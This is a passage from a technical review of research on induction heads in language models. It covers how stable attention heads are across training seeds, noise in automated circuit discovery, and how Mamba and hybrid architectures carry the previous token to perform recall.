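In the four models trained with $a = 4$, induction heads formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores than with normal weights. These models often had three induction heads, while normal ones had one or sometimes two. Setting $a = 0$ almost prevented induction heads from forming, and the model's susceptibilities to repeated pairs were about ten times smaller. Its susceptibilities to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat, so the intervention affected more than induction.

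As with Bi-Induct, more induction didn't make the model better at predicting ordinary text. In a comparison of one model per setting, normal weights gave the lowest loss, $a = 0$ gave the highest, and the two settings that promoted induction fell in between. Wang and Murfet report the scores of the extra heads but not the effect of removing them, so the third induction head may well be redundant.

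Measuring enough susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, even though the researchers covered only 4,000 steps' worth of text and then reused it. They expect this ratio to fall for larger models and suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities. Şahin and colleagues' mask, by contrast, only requires checking whether the same pair has occurred before. Using that rule to raise or lower the same tokens' weights in the 3-million-parameter model would show how much measuring susceptibilities adds.

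## Retraining the same model from different random seeds

Even when every token had its normal weight in the loss, some of Wang and Murfet's models ended training with one induction head and others with two, although they differed only in random seed. The seed fixes a model's initial weights and usually the order of its training text. Comparing runs with different seeds therefore shows how much of what researchers find in a single model is due to chance.

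### Matching heads between runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 GPT-style transformers in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of the configurations covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and with or without weight decay (a method that keeps weights small). They trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two configurations were GPT-2 small with and without weight decay, which they trained five times each on 9 billion tokens.

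Because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, they compared heads by where they attend. A head's attention weights on a prompt form a table, with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it can read from. To score a head $h$ in one run, which they call the anchor, they took four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the head's table and that of a head in another run, on the same prompt. It is 1 if the two tables are identical and 0 if the heads never attend to the same position.
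2. Average this over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in the same layer of the other run and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other runs.

With $N$ runs, $m$ for the anchor and $n$ for another run, the stability of the head is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \; \max_{h'} \; \operatorname*{mean}_{p} \; \cos\!\big(A^{m}_{h}(p),\, A^{n}_{h'}(p)\big),$$

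where $A(p)$ is a head's table on prompt $p$. For example, suppose there are two other runs. The head has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 with the heads in one of them, and 0.5 and 0.4 with the heads in the other. Its best matches are 0.9 and 0.5, so its stability is 0.7.

### Lower scores in the middle layers

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose towards the output. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the model.

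Heads moving to another layer do not fully explain this dip. When Bali and colleagues allowed a head to match any head in the other run, the scores rose slightly but the pattern stayed the same. Most best matches were still in the same layer, though heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

The dip may partly reflect how varied the heads are within each middle layer. Bali and colleagues also compared each head with the others in its own layer and found that heads in the middle layers were the least alike. If all the heads in a layer attend in much the same way, each will have a close match in another run, whatever it does with the information. Comparing each head's best match with its similarity to the other heads in its layer would help correct for this. The best of 16 candidates also tends to be a closer match than the best of 8, which could explain why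 the gap between layers was slightly smaller in models with 16 heads per layer.

Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, especially in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but some of the fall is built into the measure. Consider a previous-token head and a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the positions it can see. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their cosine similarity is

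$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n}{n}}.$$

This falls as $n$ grows, even though neither head changes its behaviour. The same happens with other fixed pairs of heads:

| Similarity to a previous-token head | 5 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Head that spreads its attention evenly | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Head that attends to the first token | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Head that attends to the current token | 0.20 | 0.02 |

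Short prompts make heads look alike because each head has few tokens to attend to. At the first position, every head has to attend to the first token. A score of 0.70 is therefore much better evidence of a match on 50 tokens than on five, where two quite different heads could produce it. Most of Bali and colleagues' results use prompts of 15 to 80 tokens, so the 0.70 in the fifth layer still indicates considerable similarity.

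### What a match in attention leaves open

One head can be the best match for several of the anchor's heads. Suppose the anchor has two previous-token heads, while another run has one previous-token head and one head that attends to the current token. Both of the anchor's heads get a score of 1.0, because both match the same previous-token head. If each head could be matched only once, one of the anchor's heads would have to pair with the current-token head, and the average score on a 50-token prompt would be 0.51.

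Even Bali and colleagues' method gives an average of 0.51 when the other run is the anchor, because the current-token head has no good match. The score can therefore depend on which run is the anchor, and their main results use one anchor per configuration.

The score also covers only the query-key half of a head, so a name mover in one run could match a negative name mover in another. Two heads with a low score may still carry out the same step, as induction and duplicate-token heads can in the indirect-object circuit.

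Finally, the choice of prompts makes the score a poor test of induction. Bali and colleagues had ChatGPT write the 100 prompts, which include openings of stories, recipes, meeting notes and pieces of code. These short texts contain few repeated phrases, so an induction head has little to match. Two heads could look alike on them and still differ in whether they continue repeated sequences. The same comparison on repeated random tokens would show whether the heads that matter for induction recur across seeds.

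### The effect of weight decay

Half of the configurations used Adam, a standard method for updating weights, and the other half used AdamW, which adds weight decay. At each update, AdamW also shrinks every weight $w$ slightly:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w).$$

Here $u$ is Adam's usual update, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, which was 0.1.

Weight decay clearly increased stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs. It made little difference in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed, so two training methods with nearly the same loss can differ in how reproducible the heads are.

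Bali and colleagues suspect that unchecked weight growth makes heads less stable. In all 18 configurations with more than two layers, layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.96. The eight two-layer configurations provide little evidence, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. Weight decay also reduced the size of the heads' outputs, as expected.

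Weight decay could produce part of the gain just by spreading attention out, without making the heads' functions any more alike. Larger query weights tend to concentrate attention, and concentrated attention is harder to match. If two heads each put all their attention on a different token, their similarity at that position is 0. If each spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens and they share nine of those tokens, the similarity is 0.9. Comparing runs whose attention is equally concentrated would test this explanation.

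Weight decay may also remove traces of the random starting weights. The smaller models had a learning rate of 0.0001 and trained on batches of five sequences of 1,024 tokens, which comes to about 390,000 updates. Over that many updates, decay alone would shrink a weight to

$$(1 - 0.0001 \times 0.1)^{390{,}000} \approx 0.02$$

of its initial value. Without decay, any part of the starting weights that training had no reason to change would remain, and this part differs between seeds. Resetting the weights to smaller random values at the start, with no decay afterwards, would help separate this effect from the growth of weights during training.

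The evidence is strongest for the smaller models, where both sets had 50 runs and used the same learning rate. In GPT-2 small, each set had only five runs, and the runs with weight decay also had twice the learning rate, so either change could have caused the improvement.

### Are the unstable heads important?

To test whether a head's stability is related to its importance, Bali and colleagues zeroed the output of each head in the anchor, measured how much the perplexity rose, and correlated this rise with stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy but generally negative, increasingly so in later layers, where removing an unstable head tended to raise perplexity more than removing a stable one.

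*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* concludes that unstable heads in deeper layers become more important than other heads in the same layer. Its plain-language summary for the ICML 2026 conference claims this only for some deeper layers, which fits the evidence better. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so small correlations could easily be due to chance. The trend across layers is somewhat more informative than any one correlation, but it comes from ablations in a single run of each configuration.

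Redundancy might explain why the heads that do the most damage when removed also vary most between seeds, if that link is real. A head that resembles others in its layer probably has substitutes, so removing it does little damage, and a similar head is likely to appear in another run. The reverse would hold for a head unlike any other in its layer. It would then be wrong to infer that the computations a model most needs vary most between seeds, because the model may always carry out the same computation but divide it differently between heads. Removing similar heads as a group would show whether the stable heads together matter as much as the unstable ones.

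### When the heads form

The timing of head formation seems to be more regular. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each size. At 16 checkpoints, Trott measured how much attention each head paid to the previous token in ten English stories, then took the highest value in each model.

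In every seed of Pythia 14M, this value began to rise sharply at around step 1,000. Across all four model sizes, the rise came between about steps 512 and 2,000. In larger models, the value started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between two models of different sizes.

These correlations exaggerate the precision of the timing. Any two curves that stay low and then rise once will correlate highly, even if one rises somewhat later. Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so Trott could have missed differences of a few hundred steps between runs. Some regularity is expected because all the seeds share a batch size and context size, which largely determine when induction heads form in Aoyama and colleagues' formula.

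The heads' locations were less regular. In Pythia 14M, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Its layer limits which layers can hold the induction heads that use it. Trott measured only the heads' attention, not their contribution to predictions.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained the models that Trott used. They added nine seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs with the originals. Each seed changes both the initial weights and how the training text is divided into sequences, so differences between the runs can't be traced to one or the other.

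Accuracy on multiple-choice questions followed much the same course in most runs. Linear classifiers trained to read seven kinds of linguistic information from the activations, such as parts of speech, also improved at similar times. But the models often chose different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally common answers, these values correspond to agreement on 78 and 63 per cent of questions.

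The runs therefore agreed most when they had just begun to give non-random answers. At that stage, they may all have relied on simple statistics such as word frequency. Later they became more accurate but agreed less, so similar progress on a benchmark doesn't imply that two runs have learned to answer the same questions.

Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were outliers. Their loss rose suddenly during training, and their final accuracy was unusual for their size. An outlier like this would strongly affect a comparison of only five runs, such as Bali and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 small models. If a head has best matches of 0.8 in three other runs and 0.3 in an abnormal fourth, its stability falls from 0.8 to 0.675.

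Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared the organisation of whole models across four seeds. They trained a two-layer model like Wang and Murfet's from each seed, calculated each token's susceptibilities, and used dimension reduction to plot each token as a point on a map. In all four seeds, tokens of the same kind, such as word endings, numbers and repeated pairs, were in similar parts of the map. The heads in the induction circuit also stood out along the same main direction of variation in every seed.

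They point out that different heads did induction in different seeds. This means little, because head numbers are arbitrary. The models also had only two layers, so the experiment couldn't show the variation in depth that Trott found. They compared the maps largely by eye, and the method that produces the maps can distort distances. The comparison is decent evidence that the four models respond to the same kinds of token in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they use the same mechanisms.

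### The same features up to a rotation

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was much more stable than the attention heads. However, they compared the streams with a different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each run, it builds a table of how similar every pair of activations is, centres the table, and then takes the cosine similarity between the tables of two runs:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K, \bar L \rangle}{\lVert \bar K \rVert \, \lVert \bar L \rVert}.$$

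CKA and attention scores are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't establish that the residual stream is more stable. The stream also includes the token embeddings and the MLPs' outputs, which could make two runs look alike even if their heads differ.

CKA does have a useful property. Because it uses only the similarities between activations within each run, it doesn't matter whether the two runs use the same directions in the stream. There is no reason why they should. If one multiplies every residual-stream vector by a rotation matrix $R$, every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by $R^\top$ on the right, the rotations cancel:

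$$(W_Q R^\top)(R x) = W_Q x.$$

Apart from some details of layer normalisation, the rotated model makes exactly the same predictions.

In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the independent researcher McCann (2026) claims that models trained from different seeds differ mainly by a rotation of their activations. McCann used nine seeds of Pythia 70M and a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. An autoencoder trained on one seed explained between −211 and 75 per cent of the variance in the other seeds' activations, depending on the layer. A negative value means that it did worse than always predicting the average. After McCann applied the rotation that best aligned each pair of seeds, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent.

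The rotations themselves looked random. For a rotation in $d$ dimensions, the distance from the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged, is

$$\lVert R - I \rVert = \sqrt{2d - 2\operatorname{tr}(R)}.$$

The sum of the diagonal entries, $\operatorname{tr}(R)$, is close to zero for a random rotation. With 512 dimensions, the distance should therefore be about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, and McCann measured 31.99. This is good evidence that the runs use unrelated directions, but it doesn't show that they learned the same features, because the directions would also be unrelated if the features were different.

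The recovery after rotation is less convincing than it looks, because the autoencoder can reconstruct activations that contain no learned features. In McCann's control on a small transformer trained to process sequences of brackets, the autoencoder explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, compared with 98 to 99 per cent for another seed's activations after rotation. A high score therefore requires little more than aligning the directions in which the activations vary most.

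A more demanding test is whether features are active on the same tokens. In Pythia 70M, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two seeds rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. Between 15 and 51 per cent of features reached a correlation above 0.5, so many features still don't correspond after rotation.

In the bracket model, McCann also tested whether the effects of removing components in one seed predicted the effects in another after alignment. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below McCann's threshold of 0.99. The models shared their input and output weights, which should have made them easier to align. They made nearly the same predictions, so the same behaviour evidently didn't require components of the same importance.

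Rotation can't explain the differences that Bali and colleagues found, either. As the cancellation above shows, rotating the whole stream leaves every query and key unchanged, and therefore every attention weight, so the heads they compared did attend to different places. Rotation would, however, affect the transfer of vectors between runs. A function vector taken from one seed would point in an arbitrary direction in another, so it would need rotating first. McCann predicts that this would work for similar vectors, but tested them between seeds only without the rotation.

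### Noise in finding circuits

Comparing attention tables involves no uncertainty about which parts of a model to include, and a run compared with itself always scores 1. Comparing circuits does involve this uncertainty, because a researcher can find different circuits in the same model.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were the indirect-object task, choosing a later year, and subject-verb agreement. They used edge attribution patching, an automated method of the kind Tigges and colleagues applied to Pythia. Patching every connection separately takes too long in most models, so the method estimates the effect of patching each one from gradients (how fast the output changes with each activation). It averages these estimates over many sentences and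 keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects.

Méloux and colleagues estimated the effects of connections in GPT-2 small from gradients and also calculated them exactly. The exact effect of a typical connection still varied between sentences, with a standard deviation about half its mean. In the gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Averaging reduces this noise, but chance can still decide whether connections near the cut-off are included. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.098 and 0.102, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 100 sentences, the standard error of each average is 0.005, which is larger than the difference between them. If the cut-off is 0.100, each connection has about a one-in-three chance of landing on the wrong side of it. A circuit's most important connections can therefore stay the same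 while its less important ones change from one measurement to the next.

To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues resampled the sentences with replacement 100 times and repeated the search. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The similarity was 0.79 with newly generated sentences and 0.80 with paraphrased ones. It is odd that new sentences gave a higher similarity than resampling, since a new set of the same size should add about as much sampling noise. The figure for paraphrases omits subject-verb agreement.

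The choice of settings sometimes had an even larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants of the method on the instruction-tuned Llama and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. For the later-year task, one circuit had a similarity of 0.086 (3 shared connections out of 35). For the indirect-object task, the lowest similarity was 0.071 (1 out of 14).

The indirect-object comparison provides little evidence about real circuits, though, because its circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 per cent of sentences. There is no particular reason to expect methods to agree when they all fail to capture the computation. The later-year result is stronger evidence, because most of those circuits gave a different answer from the model on only about 20 per cent of sentences, despite having few connections in common.

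Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity under resampling is above 0.8. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, instead try to remove the unstable parts. They repeatedly delete random examples, run an existing search on what remains, and keep only components that it selects in a large enough share $\tau$ of the trials. If each example has a probability $p$ of being deleted, the decision to include or exclude a component is guaranteed, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, to survive up to

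$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the set of examples. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, this allows five additions, deletions or replacements. Components without a clear majority either way stay undecided. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer connections than those from the ordinary search, with the same or higher accuracy.

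The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the method's other settings, and it applies to one trained model. A component could be stable when the examples are resampled and still be absent from a model trained with another seed.

To attribute a difference between circuits to the seed, one needs to know how much circuits vary when the search is repeated on one model. For example, if circuits from repeated searches of one model have an average similarity of 0.56, and circuits from two seeds have an average similarity of 0.50, most of the disagreement would exist without retraining. If the second average were 0.10, the two seeds probably produced different circuits. The same applies to circuits from different model families, where differences in the search can look like differences in the models.

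Comparing circuits across seeds would first require matching heads by what they do, using their effects on later heads and on the logits as well as their attention patterns. Méloux and colleagues didn't vary the training seed, and Bali and colleagues didn't search for circuits. A study could combine the two approaches by repeating the circuit search in each PolyPythias run, then comparing the roles of the components the search keeps.

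## Architectures that supply the previous token by another route

In a standard transformer, an induction head can match on the previous token only if an earlier layer has written that token into the residual stream. Some other architectures supply the same information without a previous-token head, so researchers can use them to test whether induction needs that head or only the information it provides.

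### Mixing each key with the one before it

Olsson and colleagues made the smallest such change in 2022. In a "smeared key" model, each head mixes the key at each position with the key before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}}.$$

Each head has one learned parameter $\alpha$, so $s$ can take any value between 0 and 1. A head with $s$ close to 1 works like an ordinary head, and a head with $s$ close to 0 matches almost entirely on the previous token.

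In the "Anna Oslo" example, if the query from the second "Anna" scores 5 with Anna's own key and 0 with every other key, then the mixed key at the first "Anna" scores $5s$ and the one at "Oslo" scores $5(1-s)$. With $s = 0.5$, the two positions get equal attention. With $s = 0.1$, the scores are 0.5 and 4.5, so "Oslo" gets $e^4$, or about 55 times, as much attention as the first "Anna". The head mixes its keys but not its values, so it copies only "Oslo" from that position.

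One layer is therefore enough for induction. Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys and compared each with an ordinary model of the same depth. The ordinary one-layer model never learned to benefit much from context. The one-layer model with smeared keys showed the same abrupt improvement as deeper transformers, and the two-layer model with smeared keys showed it earlier than its ordinary counterpart.

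This suggests that part of the usual delay comes from learning the circuit's first step. It is consistent with the clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues, in which supplying the previous-token head's output shortened the fall in loss but supplying only its attention pattern did not. A smeared key also supplies the previous token's identity, in a form that the induction head's queries can already match.

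The experiment is weaker evidence that induction accounts for the whole improvement. Smeared keys also let a head match particular pairs of tokens, which could help prediction without any induction. The smeared-key models had at most two layers, so the results provide little evidence about large models. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large benefit from context, and that bigger models may well have other mechanisms.

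### A recall test for seven architectures

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared architectures on a task called associative recall. Each sequence lists pairs of a cue and an answer, then repeats one of the cues. After A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, for example, the right prediction is 3. In the paper, each sequence had 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. All pairings were equally likely, so a model could not do the task by remembering which answers usually go with which cues.

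They trained two-layer models of several sizes. One was a standard attention model. Most of the others, including Mamba, were state-space models, which keep only a running summary of the sequence. Another model, Based, alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute.

Accuracy alone wouldn't show how a model finds the answer, so Arora and colleagues used a form of activation patching. They changed the cue in the relevant pair, for example replacing the first C above with another letter, which ruined the prediction. Then, at one position, they put back the vector that had entered the second layer in the intact run. There are three informative positions:

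- If restoring the answer's position (the 3) repairs the prediction, the first layer had moved the cue's identity there. The second layer can then match on it, as in the induction circuit.
- If restoring the final token repairs it, the first layer had already retrieved the answer.
- If restoring the cue's own position repairs it, the second layer does the whole task.

The table gives the probability of the right answer, in per cent, for models with 256-dimensional vectors.

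| | Intact | Cue changed | Cue restored | Answer's position restored | Final token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Attention and Based used one layer to attach the cue to the answer and another to find the answer. Mamba and DeltaNet retrieved the answer directly, in the first layer. Of the other three architectures, Hyena also retrieved the answer directly but gave it a probability of only 29.9 per cent, while H3 and BaseConv mostly failed.

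A one-layer Mamba also managed the recall task, as expected if Mamba needs only one layer for recall. Its accuracy was 96.25 per cent, compared with 91.25 per cent for the two-layer version. One-layer attention and one-layer Based both failed, but the Based result is not evidence about linear attention, because a one-layer Based model contains only the convolution.

### Recall without the short convolution

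Both Based and Mamba contain a short convolution, which replaces each vector with a weighted sum of itself and the few vectors before it:

$$\tilde x_t = \sum_{i=0}^{w-1} c_i \odot x_{t-i}.$$

Here $w$ is the width, $c_i$ holds a learned weight for each dimension, and $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The weights don't depend on the tokens. With a width of 2, this is close to a smeared key, except that it mixes the vectors themselves. In Mamba, the convolution comes before the recurrent part of each layer and normally has a width of 4.

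Arora and colleagues retrained Mamba with narrower convolutions. It still learned associative recall with a width of 2, but scored close to zero with no convolution or with a width of 1, which covers only the current position. The Based architecture also failed when they replaced its short convolution with one that spans the whole sequence. So both architectures needed early access to nearby tokens to learn this task.

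They then changed the cue and restored only the convolution's output in Mamba's layers. Ten of the standard models had learned the task well enough to test. In one, the convolution moved the cue's identity to the answer's position, as a previous-token head would. In the other nine, the convolution moved the identity one position further, to the next cue. In A 2 C 3, for instance, the vector at C contains both A and 2, and the recurrent part can store them together.

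Arora and colleagues first described Mamba's method as an alternative to induction, but after this result they concluded that Mamba does perform induction, with both steps inside one layer. Whether this counts as induction depends on the definition. Mamba associates the cue with the answer and then looks the answer up, but no head attends to the answer's position, so a prefix-matching score doesn't apply.

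Storing the pair at the next cue also can't be the only solution. The pair's cue is two positions back, so storing the pair there takes a convolution at least three positions wide, yet Mamba learned the task with a width of 2. Those narrower models probably associate the pair at the answer's position. Repeating the restoration inside them would settle this.

### When the pair is not adjacent

A convolution works for associative recall because the answer always comes right after its cue, but in real text the distance between related words varies. To continue "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", the model has to connect "chicken" to "John", which could be any number of words away. Arora and colleagues built an artificial version of this problem, Associative Treecall, which generates sequences from a random grammar and tests whether a model can identify which symbol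 governs another in the grammar's tree.

The architectures mostly used the same methods as before, but Mamba no longer needed its convolution. Without it, the largest Mamba model scored 93.4 per cent, slightly more than Based at 92.2. In the restoration test, restoring the answer's position now repaired most of the damage, which means Mamba had learned to attach the cue to the answer in one layer and retrieve it in the next, as attention does.

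Mamba's recurrent part can therefore do the job of a previous-token head, though it didn't learn to for associative recall. The earlier failure without a convolution was a result of this training, not a limit on what the architecture can represent. Arora and colleagues suggest that a fixed convolution suits adjacent pairs better than pairs at varying distances. This may explain why Mamba doesn't need the convolution here, but not why the recurrent part didn't learn to replace it on the easier, adjacent pairs.

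Treecall scores warrant some caution because the grammar makes some pairings more likely than others and the vocabulary has only 20 symbols. A one-layer attention model reached 74.69 per cent, which suggests that much of the task doesn't require two steps. When Arora and colleagues held back some pairings from training, their largest attention model was 95.62 per cent accurate on familiar pairings and 68.12 per cent accurate on new ones. The restoration test is better evidence than these scores because it compares the same model with and without the cue's identity.

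### Carrying, matching and copying in hybrid models

Many newer language models are hybrids that combine a few layers of full attention with less compute-intensive layers that are recurrent or attend only to nearby tokens. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how induction works in such models. They distinguish three functions that correspond closely to the three parts that Singh and colleagues clamped. Carrying brings the previous token's identity to the position of the token that the model will later copy. Matching uses the current token to select that position. Copying passes on the token at that position.

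In a hybrid, the cheaper layers do most of the carrying, and the next full-attention layer does the matching and copying. With "Anna Oslo … Ben Lima … Anna", Cheng and colleagues measured the logit of "Oslo" minus the logit of "Lima". They disrupted carrying by replacing what a cheaper layer wrote around the "Oslo" position with what it would have written after a different name. Then they put back one thing only, the key vector that the full-attention layer had computed at "Oslo" in the intact run. The recovery is

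$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{damaged}}}{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{damaged}}},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, averaged over prompts. A recovery of 100 per cent means that the damage affected the answer entirely through this one key.

| Model | Effect of the damage | Regained by restoring the key | Recovery (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, one recurrent and one attention layer | 4.42 | 4.42 | 100.0 |
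| Recurrent hybrid, 79M parameters | 2.71 | 2.68 | 98.9 |
| Recurrent hybrid, 318M | 2.22 | 1.84 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 1.42 | 98.3 |
| Local-attention hybrid, 79M, window of 2 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 100.2 |
| Local-attention hybrid, 79M, window of 8 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 100.5 |

The first four rows are in logits and the last two in nats of loss. Qwen3.5-4B is a released language model, so the result extends beyond models the researchers trained.

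The figure for the 318-million-parameter model is harder to interpret because Cheng and colleagues restored the key separately in two full-attention layers and added the gains of 1.33 and 0.51 logits. Restoring both keys at once might have given a different total. A separate test with a single attention layer recovered 80.5 per cent, so in this model some of the carried information probably affects the answer in another way.

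Restoring the value vector at "Oslo" instead regained at most 0.17 logits in any of the models, and 0.03 in Qwen3.5-4B. This control shows that the damage had hardly affected what the model copies. Restoring the query at the second "Anna" also regained almost nothing, but that is less informative because the damage was at "Oslo" and had little chance to affect the query before the attention layer.

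The test shows where the trained models use the previous token, but not which component brings it there. To find that component in the recurrent hybrids, Cheng and colleagues removed parts of the short convolutions. The recurrent layers in these models have queries, keys and values, as attention heads do, and each passes through its own convolution. In the 79-million-parameter model, the logit difference was 2.54 with the convolutions intact. Limiting the convolutions to the current and previous token raised it slightly. Removing all earlier tokens from the query convolution lowered it by 2.69, which eliminated it, while doing the same to the value convolution lowered it by only 0.34. The 318-million-parameter model gave similar results, though Cheng and colleagues tested only one checkpoint of each size.

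### Narrow windows and early circuits

In sliding-window attention, each position can attend only to itself and a fixed number of positions before it. A window of 2 covers the current token and the previous one. Cheng and colleagues trained hybrids with windows of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on web text. Where they compared seeds, they used three full-attention or local-attention runs per setting. Carrying formed earliest with the narrowest window. The advantage was less clear for matching, which at the lowest thresholds began no earlier with the narrowest window than with an intermediate one.

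One likely reason is that a narrow window makes an untrained head more useful. A head that spreads its attention evenly puts half of it on the previous token with a window of 2, but only a sixteenth with a window of 16. Muşat and colleagues' proof suggests that this could matter a lot, because in it an even average over earlier tokens was enough to start the matching.

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) also links small windows to early retrieval, though in models with much wider windows. When the local windows were small, training began much earlier to adjust the full-attention heads that retrieve distant information. The model with a 2,048-token window ended up with noticeably fewer such heads. The paper calls this "Large-Window Laziness". Presumably, local layers with a 2,048-token window handle much of the retrieval, which leaves the full-attention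 layers less to learn. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) similarly found that hybrids with shorter windows were better at retrieval in texts longer than their training texts.

A narrow window also limits what a key can contain. Each local layer with a window of $W$ can bring information forward by $W-1$ positions, so $L$ such layers reach back at most

$$L(W-1)$$

positions. In Cheng and colleagues' models, three local layers come before the first full-attention layer. With a window of 2 they can reach back three tokens, and the measured effect of a token four back was exactly zero. With wider windows it was about 0.5 logits.

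This matters when the previous token isn't enough. In "Anna chose Oslo and Ben chose Rome", both cities follow "chose", so the key at "Oslo" has to include "Anna" as well. Saanum and colleagues' induction heads used context from a previous-token head to solve a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues tested the limit of the local layer's reach in a small model with one local layer and one attention layer. The model was right every time when the name was within reach, but its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the rate expected from choosing at random between the two candidates, when the name was one position too far back.

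Recurrent hybrids also developed carrying and matching earlier than a full-attention transformer in the same kind of language training. Their advantage looked much larger in a shorter experiment on artificial lookup tasks, but the full-attention model there had no position embeddings, and without them it is hard to attend to the previous token. After 1,500 steps, the local-attention hybrid was right 100 per cent of the time on the simplest task, the recurrent hybrid 99.7 and full attention 25. Arora and colleagues found that removing position embeddings lowered a standard attention model's accuracy on associative recall from 100 to 5.62 per cent. The language-training comparison is fairer because all of those models had position embeddings.

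### Recall through a stronger memory

A recurrent layer can also answer directly from its own state, as Mamba does. Cheng and colleagues studied the competition between these two routes in a small model with one recurrent layer followed by one attention layer. Leaving out the final processing, each head in the recurrent layer outputs

$$\text{output}_t = \frac{v_t + g\,r_t}{\sqrt{1 + g^2/4}}, \qquad r_t = \sum_{j<t} \beta_j\,\gamma^{\,t-j}\,(k_j \cdot q_t)\,v_j.$$

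Here $v_t$ is the value at the current position, and $r_t$ is what the head reads from its memory. An earlier value $v_j$ contributes more if its key $k_j$ matches the current query $q_t$, and $\beta_j$ controls how strongly the layer stored it. The retention $\gamma$ sets how fast memories fade, and the gain $g$ sets how much the memory contributes to the output. After 20 tokens, a memory keeps less than a millionth of its strength with $\gamma = 0.5$, but 82 per cent with $\gamma = 0.99$.

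With a weak memory ($\gamma = 0.5$, $g = 0.5$), the model was right 93.0 per cent of the time. Disrupting carrying lowered the logit difference by 7.07, while disrupting the recurrent layer's output at the final token had no effect. With a strong memory ($\gamma = 0.99$, $g = 3.5$), the model was right 97.7 per cent of the time. Disrupting carrying had no effect, while disrupting the recurrent layer's output at the final token lowered the logit difference by 24.67. The strong-memory model had practically no induction circuit between its layers.

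Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model scored the right answer above one wrong candidate, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The small difference between 93.0 and 97.7 is therefore unimportant, but the change of route is much too large to be noise.

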